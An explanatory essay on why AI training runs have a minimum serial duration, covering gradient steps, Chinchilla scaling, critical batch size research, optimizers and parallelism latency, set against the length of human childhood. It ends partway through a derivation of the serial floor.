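# Serial time limits on AI training runs and the length of human childhood

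## Training steps, childhood and the comparison between them

A serial time limit is the minimum time a job takes however many machines work on it. Training a large AI model has such a limit because each of its many small updates starts from the result of the one before, so a developer with unlimited chips would still have to wait for the updates to run in sequence. Humans also take a long time to become competent, far longer than other apes, and one explanation is that a large brain needs those years to learn. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, compared the two cases in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He likened humans having larger brains and longer childhoods than chimpanzees to giving a bigger model more training time. How close the comparison is depends on what takes the time in each case, which is easier to analyze for AI training.

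### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its parameters are arranged in layers. The first layer turns the input into lists of numbers, each later layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer's output becomes the prediction. The smaller of the two models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has 8.59 billion parameters in 32 layers, which is modest by current standards.

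OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes one round of training, or gradient step. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the layers in order and predicts the next token at each position. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. These sensitivities, averaged over the batch, make up the gradient. Finally, an update rule (Adam is a common one) shifts every parameter a little in the direction that should lower the loss. The next step uses fresh text and the new parameters.

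Slides for a Stanford course (2021) list the dependence between steps among the things that make training awkward to split up. The gradient for step 1,001 is computed at the parameter values that step 1,000 produces, so it has to wait until step 1,000 ends. Machines can use slightly out-of-date parameters instead of waiting for one another, but according to OpenAI such asynchronous schemes hurt learning efficiency, and in practice people mostly have the machines wait.

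The number of steps in a training run is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, which is the number of tokens processed in each step. The two LLM-jp-4 models trained on the same 6.3 trillion tokens in their first phase. The smaller model used batches of 512 text sequences and needed 3,000,000 steps, while the larger used batches of 1,024 and needed 1,500,000. These figures imply about 4,100 tokens per sequence, so the batches held roughly 2 million and 4 million tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 17-trillion-token run in which the batch size increased partway through to about 134 million tokens. At that size, the whole run would take only about 127,000 steps.

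Larger batches reduce the number of sequential steps a training run needs, up to a threshold called the critical batch size. Beyond that size, adding data to each step saves few further steps.

### What extra chips can and cannot share

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe four ways to divide the work among them, and argue that there are no others for the matrix multiplications that dominate training. Different chips can process different parts of the batch, compute different slices of one large matrix multiplication inside a layer, hold different layers, or, in a "mixture of experts" model, hold different groups of parameters (the experts). In such a model, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters.

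Splitting by layers differs from the other ways of splitting the work because layer 20 cannot start on a piece of text until layer 19 has finished with it. To keep the chips busy, engineers cut the batch into small pieces and send them through one behind another, as on an assembly line. This raises the amount of text processed per hour but does not shorten the time any one piece takes, and the parameters cannot change until the last piece has gone up through the layers and back down. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore call the number of layers and the number of steps "inherently serial", and treat batch size, layer width and the number of experts as the dimensions that can be shared among chips.

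The general rule for jobs of this mixed kind is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967. If a fraction $s$ of a job has to run in sequence and $n$ machines share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

If a job takes 100 days on one machine and 1% of it is serial, one day of the work must be done in sequence and the other 99 can be divided among machines. With 100 machines the job takes 1.99 days, about 50 times faster. With 1,000 it takes 1.1 days, about 91 times faster. With a million it takes a few seconds more than one day, and no number of machines can make it more than 100 times faster.

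Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more machines usually take on bigger problems. If all the extra work can be split among the machines, the serial part stops mattering much. AI developers have behaved this way, training larger models as their clusters grew. The question for training is therefore whether its serial part grows with the model. That serial part, called the serial floor, is the number of steps times the shortest possible time per step. The shortest possible step time depends on the number of layers and on latency, the delay before any one operation or message finishes.

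### The Chinchilla rule

What ties the number of steps to the size of the model is a result from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should spend a fixed budget of training compute, meaning the total arithmetic in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens the bill is roughly $6ND$ FLOP, so a developer can buy a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with the formula

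$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The next term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too few tokens. With a fixed budget, raising $N$ reduces the first penalty and increases the second, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate $N$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with the budget only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. Their measured values are close, so the ratio stays close to 20. When the number of parameters doubles, the number of tokens should double too, which quadruples the compute.

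Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

The finding has held up reasonably well for the question it addressed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites other groups who also found that tokens and parameters should grow at about the same rate, one of which found that cleaner data favours a lower ratio. Developers no longer follow the figure of 20 closely because it minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model trained for a very long time is cheaper to serve to millions of users. *Agentic Large Language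 Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites the same motive for Google's Gemma models, whose token counts work out at more than 850 per parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that a model trained this way is smaller and sees more tokens for the same compute, so it needs more sequential steps at a given batch size. Using a ratio of 20 therefore, if anything, underestimates the serial floor.

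### The juvenile period

An animal's juvenile period is the time from weaning to reproductive maturity, and "childhood" in the everyday sense covers most of it. Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2022), in *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation*, note that human parents provide for their young for longer than other great apes do, and that humans reach sexual maturity later. Anthropologists heavily debate why, and learning is one of several proposed explanations.

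### The comparison as an argument

Shulman's version of the comparison concerned the total amount of learning. A larger brain running for more years does more computation, but Shulman argued that animals can't do much of it because they die too soon. An animal with an even chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving thirty months, so learning for ten times as long is of almost no use to it. Shulman added that, by the Chinchilla rule, a human-sized brain should train for many millions of years. He concluded that AI developers avoid the problem, because using more GPUs raises the cost only about proportionally and a model faces no comparable risk of death during training.

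That holds to the extent that adding chips can shorten training. The argument that learning time limits size, in machines as well as brains, starts from the part of learning that adding chips cannot shorten. It has three premises.

1. Part of learning must happen in sequence.
2. That part grows with the size of the learner.
3. The total time available for learning is capped.

If all three hold, then beyond some size the sequential part takes longer than the time available, so useful size also has a limit.

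For a model, the sequence in the first premise is the series of gradient steps and, within each step, the pass through the layers. For a child, it would be the order in which skills build on one another, along with the fact that nobody can live through two periods of time at once.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 70 billion parameters should be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 350,000 steps at 4 million tokens a batch (a size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take as typical). A model twice the size needs 700,000 steps unless the batch can double too. So the premise depends on the useful batch size growing more slowly than the model, and on the Chinchilla rule itself. Before 2022, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most new compute into a larger model and adding tokens only slowly. Van Duijn and colleagues report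 that the ideal number of steps under that advice rises as compute to the power 0.03, so a run with a thousand times the compute would need only about a quarter more steps. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same run needs about 32 times the tokens, so its batch would have to be about 32 times larger to keep the number of steps constant. For brains, the premise is that a bigger one needs more years of experience before it provides a net benefit.

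Mortality and the need to reproduce cap the total time available to animals. For models, developers set the cap, and they do not let runs go on for years, though in principle they could.

The word "useful" in the conclusion matters because a company could still build an enormous network and train it for as many steps as fit. The result would probably be roughly like Gopher, which had four times Chinchilla's parameters but was trained on far too little text, and performed worse. The conclusion also requires the sequential part to keep growing. If it levels off before it fills the available time, premises one and three can both be true and no cap follows.

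### Three ways to be limited by time

People say that "time" limits a training run, or a childhood, when they mean quite different things.

One limit on training time is the serial floor, the shortest time a run could take however much money is spent, unless the method of learning or the speed of a single operation changes. The childhood equivalent is the time a young brain would still need with unlimited food, perfect safety and the best teachers.

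Training runs and childhoods can also be long because resources are scarce. A run may last three months because the developer has too few chips to do the total arithmetic any faster. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained for 72 days on 16,000 GPUs. Twice as many GPUs, working equally well, would have taken about 36 days, so the need to do steps in order explains at most half of the 72 days. For children, the scarce resource may be food energy. Shulman put the brain's share of human metabolic energy at 20%, and higher in young children. A body that cannot supply enough energy for both fast growth and such a brain may have to grow slowly, however much there is to learn.

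Training and childhood also both reach a point where the drawbacks of continuing outweigh the benefits. Epoch AI thinks training runs are unlikely to exceed a year because algorithms keep improving, and eventually a developer does better to start a new run with the better algorithms than to continue the old one. For an animal, each further year of learning delays reproduction and adds another year in which it might die before having offspring.

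The three-premise argument is about the serial floor reaching the stopping point. A shortage of chips or food can make a run or a childhood just as long, but it puts no ceiling on size, because a larger supply would shorten the time. A duration alone, such as 72 days or 15 years, cannot show whether the serial floor, the stopping point or scarcity is responsible.

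## The critical batch size and how it grows

As models get larger, the growth in the serial part of training depends on how fast the critical batch size grows. If it grew in proportion to the training data, a model that needed ten times the tokens could use batches ten times the size and finish in the same number of steps.

### Why larger batches help, and then stop helping

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the average gradient over all the text the model could learn from. A sentence about cricket and a line of Python push the parameters in different directions, and most of each push is specific to that piece of text. Averaging cancels these differences and keeps what the examples have in common. With $B$ independent examples, the variance of the average is $1/B$ of the variance of a single example, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, and quadrupling the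 batch size halves it.

When the gradient estimate is mostly noise, one step with twice the data achieves about as much as two steps in a row, so doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is close to the true gradient, a second batch would give nearly the same answer, so extra data helps little. Even a perfect gradient does not permit an arbitrarily long step, because it gives the slope only at the current parameter values. The slope changes as the parameters move, and processing more text at the starting point does not show what it will be further along.

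McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let $G$ be the true gradient and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the single-example gradients, which measures how widely they scatter around $G$ and in which directions. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose the optimizer takes a step of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples. Keeping terms up to second order and averaging over all the batches it might have drawn, the new loss is

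$$L - \epsilon |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(G^T H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

The $\epsilon$ term is the reduction in loss from moving downhill. The $\epsilon^2$ term is the increase in loss from curvature, and it has two parts. $G^T H G$ would be there even with a perfect gradient. $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/B$ comes from noise, which moves the parameters in wrong directions, and it shrinks as the batch grows.

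Setting the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ to zero gives the best step size, $|G|^2$ divided by the bracket. Putting that back into the formula gives the expected improvement in the loss:

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{|G|^4}{2\left(G^T H G + \mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/B\right)} = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B^*/B}, \qquad B^* = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^T H G}.$$

Here $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement from a noise-free step, and $B^*$ is the batch size at which the two parts of the cost are equal. McCandlish and colleagues call $B^*$ the gradient noise scale. If the loss curves equally in every direction, it simplifies to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$, the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Developers can measure this simpler version during a run with almost no extra computation, because the chips already compute gradients on pieces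 of the batch before averaging them.

A step with batch size $B$ makes $1/(1 + B^*/B)$ of the progress of a noise-free step, so a run needs $1 + B^*/B$ times as many of them. If $S_{\min}$ is the number of noise-free steps that would reach a given loss, the run takes

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B^*}{B}\right)$$

steps. Multiplying by $B$ gives the data it processes,

$$E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B^*}\right), \qquad E_{\min} = B^* S_{\min}.$$

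The noise scale changes during training, but adding up the steps gives the same two formulas, with $B^*$ as an average of the noise scale over the run. The critical batch size is the value of $B^*$ that best fits the number of steps and amount of data that real runs need, and it can be predicted from the gradients using the noise scale.

Suppose a model needs at least 100,000 steps to reach some loss and has a critical batch size of 4 million tokens. It then needs at least 400 billion tokens of data.

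| Batch size | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| $B^*/10$ (0.4 million tokens) | 1,100,000 | 440 billion |
| $B^*$ (4 million) | 200,000 | 800 billion |
| $10B^*$ (40 million) | 110,000 | 4.4 trillion |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the steps 5.5-fold and uses 1.8 times the data. The next tenfold increase cuts the steps only 1.8-fold and uses 5.5 times the data. Compute rises with the data because the model is the same, so the developer would pay for more than five times the arithmetic to save less than half the steps. No batch size gets the run below 100,000 steps.

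The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, a nearly perfect step size and a loss surface smooth enough for the second-order approximation. Language models are not trained with plain gradient descent, and McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged "many unfounded assumptions". They relied on experiments to show that the formula was useful anyway.

### What the experiments found

For each task, they trained at a wide range of batch sizes, searched separately for the best learning rate (the step size) at each one, and recorded how many steps and examples it took to reach a set level of performance. They then fitted the curve above and compared the resulting critical batch size with the simpler noise scale from a single run. Some of their results, in images, tokens or game frames:

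| Task | Critical batch size early in training | Average over the run | Noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting words (Billion Word) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | not measured | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

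The curve fitted most tasks well. The noise scale was less accurate, about four times too high for the digits and ten times too low for one-against-one Dota, but it tracked the critical batch size over about six orders of magnitude. Harder tasks had larger critical batch sizes, plausibly because their examples differ more from one another, so it takes more of them to find what they share.

The noise scale for Dota, a complicated team strategy game, was roughly a thousand times that for Atari games, but training a Dota agent took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. McCandlish and colleagues suggested that much of the extra compute for more capable models might therefore run in parallel rather than add serial steps.

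At about the same time, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) at Google Brain ran a larger study, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, in which they trained 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of model, dataset and optimizer. In every combination, doubling the batch at first halved the number of steps, then saved less and less, and finally saved nothing. Depending on the combination, the halving ended at batches of 16 to 8,192 examples, and the largest batch that still saved any steps ranged from about 500 to about 65,000.

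Shallue and colleagues also explained why earlier studies disagreed about whether large batches produce worse models. Many of those studies had tuned the learning rate for one batch size and set it for the others by a rule of thumb, which favours the tuned size. When Shallue and colleagues tuned every batch size separately, they found no evidence that large batches harmed the finished model, although some needed extra measures against overfitting. The main drawback of a large batch is therefore the extra compute.

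### What makes the critical batch size grow

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies between examples relative to the true gradient. As the loss falls, the true gradient shrinks while the variation stays about the same, so the noise scale rises. In the Billion Word task above, the critical batch size began at 700 tokens and averaged 100,000 over the run. Intuitively, a new model can learn from almost any text that "the" is common, whereas a well-trained one is learning rare facts and subtle patterns, and only a large sample contains enough examples of them.

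The number of parameters roughly cancels out of the ratio, so McCandlish and colleagues expected model size to matter only because larger models reach lower losses. They tested this on LSTMs, an older kind of language network, in three sizes. At the same loss, all three had about the same noise scale, and the larger ones reached higher noise scales only later, when their loss had fallen further.

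Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, tested the same idea on transformers, the architecture of modern language models. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, at batch sizes from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens each. For each model, they took the loss it reached with a small batch on about 20 tokens per parameter as the target, then counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach it. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that needed no more than 20% extra data.

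When they increased model size and data together, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of either. They then separated the two:

- With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as model size to the power 0.087. Doubling the model raised it by about 6%.
- With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, they varied the data from about a quarter of the Chinchilla amount to four times as much. The critical batch size grew about as fast as it had when both increased.

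So the growth came almost entirely from the amount of text the model had trained on. The size of the collection that text came from had no consistent effect in Shallue's experiments. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why model size should matter so little. With a suitable initialization, the training path of a very wide network approaches a fixed limit, so past some width, making the network wider changes neither its progress nor its response to batch size.

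If a run with $D$ tokens uses batches proportional to $D^{0.47}$, its number of steps is proportional to $D/D^{0.47} = D^{0.53}$. Ten times the data then takes $10^{0.53}$, or about 3.4, times as many steps. Doubling the training data of the 70-billion-parameter model would raise its 350,000 steps to about 505,000, compared with 700,000 if the batch size stayed fixed.

The serial part therefore grows because a larger model needs more tokens, but it grows much more slowly than the model does. This is why Zhang and colleagues present larger batches as a practical way to push back the latency wall, the model size beyond which a run cannot finish in a fixed time.

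The exponent of 0.47 depends on how the critical batch size is defined. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run uses 20% more data than the minimum. McCandlish and colleagues define it as the size at which a run uses twice the minimum, and in their formula 20% extra data corresponds to a batch one-fifth as large. The fitted curves that Zhang and colleagues published give the 1.2-billion-parameter model a critical batch size of about 1.3 million tokens by their definition and about 5.7 million by the older one. The older definition also gives faster growth across the five models, with an exponent of about 0.6.

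The same curves give $S_{\min}$, the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch, which determines the serial floor. It rose from about 1,300 steps for the smallest model to about 3,900 for the largest, which had 14 times as much data. The minimum number of steps therefore grew as about the 0.4 power of the data, close to what the headline exponent implies. This agreement is reassuring because $S_{\min}$ does not depend on how much waste a developer will accept.

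The second caution is about scale. The largest of these runs used about 25 billion tokens, while Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion, nearly sixty times as many. Extrapolating the fit to Chinchilla's scale gives a critical batch size of roughly 9 million tokens by the 20% definition, which is plausible but well beyond the range of the data.

### The batch size that gives the lowest loss

The critical batch size is the largest batch that can reach a given loss without wasting much compute, which matters to a developer who wants to finish training quickly. A developer with a fixed amount of text and no deadline would instead want the batch size that gives the lowest final loss. People often use figures for one as if they were figures for the other.

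By the formula above, the answer to the second question is always the smallest possible batch, since the data a run needs always increases with $B$. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the loss for a given number of tokens instead improves as the batch grows up to some size, then gets worse. The optimizer's settings may be part of the reason very small batches do worse. Adam and AdamW scale each parameter's step by a running average of its squared gradients, and Zhang and colleagues found that a longer average helped small-batch runs substantially.

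Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, describes both effects by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two. Writing $M$ for the batch size in tokens and $K$ for the number of steps, the final loss is

$$L(N, M, K) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{P}{M^{\beta}} + \frac{Q}{K^{\gamma}}.$$

The term in $M$ is the penalty for noisy steps, and the term in $K$ is the penalty for taking too few of them. Since $MK = D$, a larger batch reduces the first penalty and increases the second. The loss is lowest at a batch size proportional to $D^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Substituting that batch size into the formula gives the original Chinchilla formula.

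Schaipp fitted the law to a large published collection of runs that varied model size, tokens and batch size. The best batch size was proportional to tokens to the power 0.566. The original analysis of the collection, which looked for the best batch size directly, had found almost exactly the same relationship. The three-term version recovered nearly the same rule from 28% of the runs, using two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data.

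The formula also shows most clearly what unlimited chips could achieve. As the batch grows without limit, the third term disappears, but the penalty for too few steps stays, and only more steps can reduce it. On this collection, the fitted value of $E$, the loss of a perfect model, came out near zero, which cannot be right for real text. Schaipp takes this as a sign that the law does not fully capture the effect of model size. The batch-size exponent seems more reliable, since a second collection gave a similar, slightly steeper one.

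The Chinese developer DeepSeek measured the same kind of optimum in 2024 and found faster growth. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's rule as the best batch size being proportional to training compute to the power 0.327. Schaipp converts this to a power of 0.69 in tokens, using DeepSeek's own relation between compute and tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed slower growth in their analysis of data movement, with batch size rising only as compute to the power 1/6. That is a power of 1/3 in tokens under the Chinchilla rule, where compute rises with the square of the tokens.

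| Rule | What it describes | Power of tokens | Steps for ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | assumed batch size | 0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | critical batch size | 0.47 | 3.4 times |
| Schaipp | lowest-loss batch size | 0.57 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek | lowest-loss batch size | 0.69 | 2.1 times |

The two optimum rules are not strictly comparable with the other two. A developer can save time by using a batch size above the one that gives the lowest loss, accepting a slightly worse model or paying for more tokens, so the number of steps at the lowest-loss batch size is not a minimum. That number is still useful because it is how many steps a developer would choose with no time pressure.

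All four exponents are below 1, the value at which the number of steps would stay constant as the data grew. If the data grew a hundredfold from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the number of steps would grow by a factor of about 4 under DeepSeek's rule and about 22 under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption. A run would therefore reach the latency wall at a much smaller size under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption.

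Extrapolated to the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, Schaipp's rule gives a best batch size of about 5 million tokens, and DeepSeek's gives nearly 20 million. A fourfold difference is not bad for fits extended well beyond most of their data, but it means that a developer planning a larger run cannot simply look up the right batch size.

### Measuring it partway through a run

Both approaches so far assign one batch size to a whole run, although the noise scale rises as training proceeds. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points in a run. They used copies of two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at many stages of training. From each copy they started several branches with different batch sizes and trained each branch on 2 billion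 tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. When they multiplied the batch size by $k$, they multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, which theory recommends for Adam.

The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were much alike, which supports Zhang's finding that model size hardly affects the critical batch size. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same pattern over time. Developers had relied on it in practice, including for GPT-3, but its derivation assumed plain gradient descent and even curvature, and neither holds for a language model trained with Adam.

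The levelling off is the most worrying result for anyone hoping that batches will keep growing. If the critical batch size stops growing at some value, then beyond that point the number of serial steps grows in proportion to the extra data. Merrill and colleagues worked out that Zhang's rule would follow if the critical batch size within a run grew as the square root of the tokens so far. If it grew only logarithmically, so would the best single batch size for a whole run. They could not say whether their measured curve was consistent with the square-root rule.

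The plateau is better read as a cautious lower estimate than as a hard limit. Changing the batch size disturbs the optimizer and makes the loss jump, and each branch has only 2 billion tokens in which to recover. At 8,192 documents a batch, the largest size Merrill and colleagues tried, that is about 60 steps. A batch size that needed 200 steps to settle would count as a failure even if it did just as well from then on. They acknowledge that a longer window might give larger values.

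### Batches that grow during training

If the critical batch size starts small and rises, a fixed batch is too large at the beginning or too small at the end. McCandlish and colleagues worked out the ideal schedule in 2018. Increasing the batch reduces the number of steps but uses more examples, at a rate of $B^2/B^*$ extra examples per step saved. If that rate is higher at one stage of training than at another, moving some examples from the first stage to the second saves steps without increasing the total number of examples. The best schedule therefore keeps the rate constant, which means growing the batch with the square root of the noise scale. They tested this on a network that reads house numbers in photographs, where the theory predicted a saving of only about 4%. The measured benefit was somewhat larger, and they could not determine why.

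Merrill and colleagues tried a simpler schedule at a much larger scale. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They then trained on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. For comparison, they repeated the training with the batch size fixed at 1,024 and at 4,096.

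| Batch size | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Growing from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

(Lower is better in the last two columns.) Merrill and colleagues present the result by comparing the growing batch with the small one: it saved 43% of the steps and ended with a slightly better loss. But the fixed large batch saved 75% of the steps, and its loss was only 0.002 worse than the small batch's. A developer whose main concern was time might well choose the large batch. On question answering, the small batch did best and the large one worst, and the differences were larger. These were also single runs, and a repeat could plausibly reverse a loss gap as small as 0.005.

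Zhou and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found a different reason to grow the batch during training. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that with this schedule, the loss curves for different batch sizes cross. At first the smaller batch reaches a given loss with less data, as the classic formula implies, but below a certain loss the larger batch needs less. This is probably because, at a constant learning rate, small batches jostle the parameters too much for them to settle, while larger batches jostle them less.

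Zhou and colleagues replaced the classic curve with one in three pieces, which has a smallest batch size that can reach a given loss and a best batch size that reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls. They fitted the curve to five models of up to 1 billion parameters, and all runs used the same learning rate regardless of batch size. Given what Shallue and colleagues found about separate tuning, some of the crossing may come from a learning rate that suited the large batches better. Zhou's result describes training at one fixed learning rate well, which is a common way to train, but it does not show that the classic formula fails when the learning rate is tuned for each batch size.

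In their main test they raised the batch in stages from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and 6 million, changing it every 125 billion tokens, and compared this with a constant 4 million. Their mixture-of-experts model had a lower loss throughout with the growing batch. The four stages took about 140,000 steps, against 125,000 for the constant batch, so the growing batch improved the model but did not shorten training. Whether a growing batch shortens training depends on how large it gets and how soon, and a developer could use one either to finish sooner or to end with a better model.

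### How the optimizer changes the limit

The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, so it can grow because a run needs more data or because it needs fewer steps. Only a fall in $S_{\min}$ lowers the serial floor. A change of optimizer can lower $S_{\min}$, and experiments show that the improvement comes at large batch sizes. When batches are small, gradient noise limits progress, so a better optimizer makes little difference. When batches are large, the noise is mostly gone and curvature is the main limit. The loss surface is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so a step short enough to be safe in the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the flat ones.

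Momentum is the simplest remedy. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, which cancels the back-and-forth movement in steep directions and accumulates the slow progress in flat ones. Shallue and colleagues found that momentum helped a great deal at large batch sizes but not at small ones. For one small image network, doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps up to a batch of 16 examples with plain gradient descent, and up to 256 with momentum. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Adam, where momentum made little difference at small batch sizes and more with each doubling.

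Preconditioning goes further by rescaling the gradient to even out the steep and flat directions. Adam does a limited version of this, one parameter at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing, in a simplified mathematical model of training, that stronger preconditioning can raise the critical batch size. In 2018, Shallue and colleagues guessed that optimizers that estimate curvature would gain the most from large batches.

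Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024, takes this approach. It rescales the update for each parameter matrix so that it is about equally large in all of the matrix's directions, whereas Adam's update is usually concentrated in a few. That should help most when noise is low, and so should let developers use larger batches before they waste compute. Arcee used Muon for Trinity Large, a 17-trillion-token run that moved to batches of about 134 million tokens. Schaipp's rule, which comes from AdamW runs, would put the lowest-loss batch for that much data at about 20 million. We can't tell from one run how much of the difference is due to the optimizer and how much to Arcee's willingness to use extra compute to finish sooner, but a rule fitted to one optimizer may be a poor guide to runs that use another.

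## Depth, latency and the largest run that fits in a fixed time

The critical batch size largely determines how many steps a run needs. The minimum time for a run also depends on how short each step can be, which is limited by the number of layers and by small delays that extra chips do not remove.

### The shortest possible step

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyze a simplified network in which each layer multiplies its input by one large matrix of parameters and then multiplies the result by another. Every multiplication needs the output of the one before it, so the forward pass is a chain of two multiplications per layer. The backward pass is another chain of the same length, running from the last layer to the first. A network with 100 layers therefore has 400 multiplications that must happen in order. (The backward pass also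 computes gradients for the parameters, but the next layer down does not have to wait for those.)

Adding chips can shorten the arithmetic in each multiplication, but two delays remain. First, each chip takes time to start a calculation and fetch the numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed smaller and smaller multiplications on an Nvidia A100 GPU and found that the time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). Second, chips that share a multiplication have to combine their partial results over a network before the next one can begin. A single message over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, takes about 1 microsecond, and combining results among the eight GPUs in one server takes about 10. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds per multiplication for the two delays combined.

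These delays are negligible in current runs. By their estimate, each large multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, took a GPU about a millisecond, over a hundred times as long as the delay. Developers could divide such a multiplication among many more chips before the delay took up most of the time.

### Four ways to split the work

Data parallelism, which divides the batch among groups of chips, adds very little delay because the groups sum their gradients only once per step. The critical batch size limits how far it can scale.

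Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside a layer among chips. Like data parallelism, it makes each chip's multiplication smaller and therefore faster. But the chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so the network delay recurs throughout the chain.

Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips, so each piece of the batch has to travel between them. The chips holding the last layers sit idle until the first piece arrives. If a pipeline has $p$ stages and the batch is split into $m$ pieces, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for a fraction $(p-1)/(p-1+m)$ of the time. With eight stages, that is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64. Better schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they need many pieces, which makes the step longer.

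Expert parallelism, for mixture-of-experts models, usually adds a message at every layer, because each token has to reach the chip that holds its expert.

None of the four shortens the chain of multiplications. Even with unlimited chips, a step takes at least the number of multiplications in the chain times the delay of each one.

### Deriving the latency wall

Let $L$ be the number of layers, $\tau$ the delay per multiplication, $b$ the batch size in tokens and $D$ the number of training tokens. Two multiplications per layer in each direction make the shortest step $4L\tau$. The run has $D/b$ steps, so the serial floor is

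$$T_{\text{floor}} = 4L\tau \cdot \frac{D}{b}.$$

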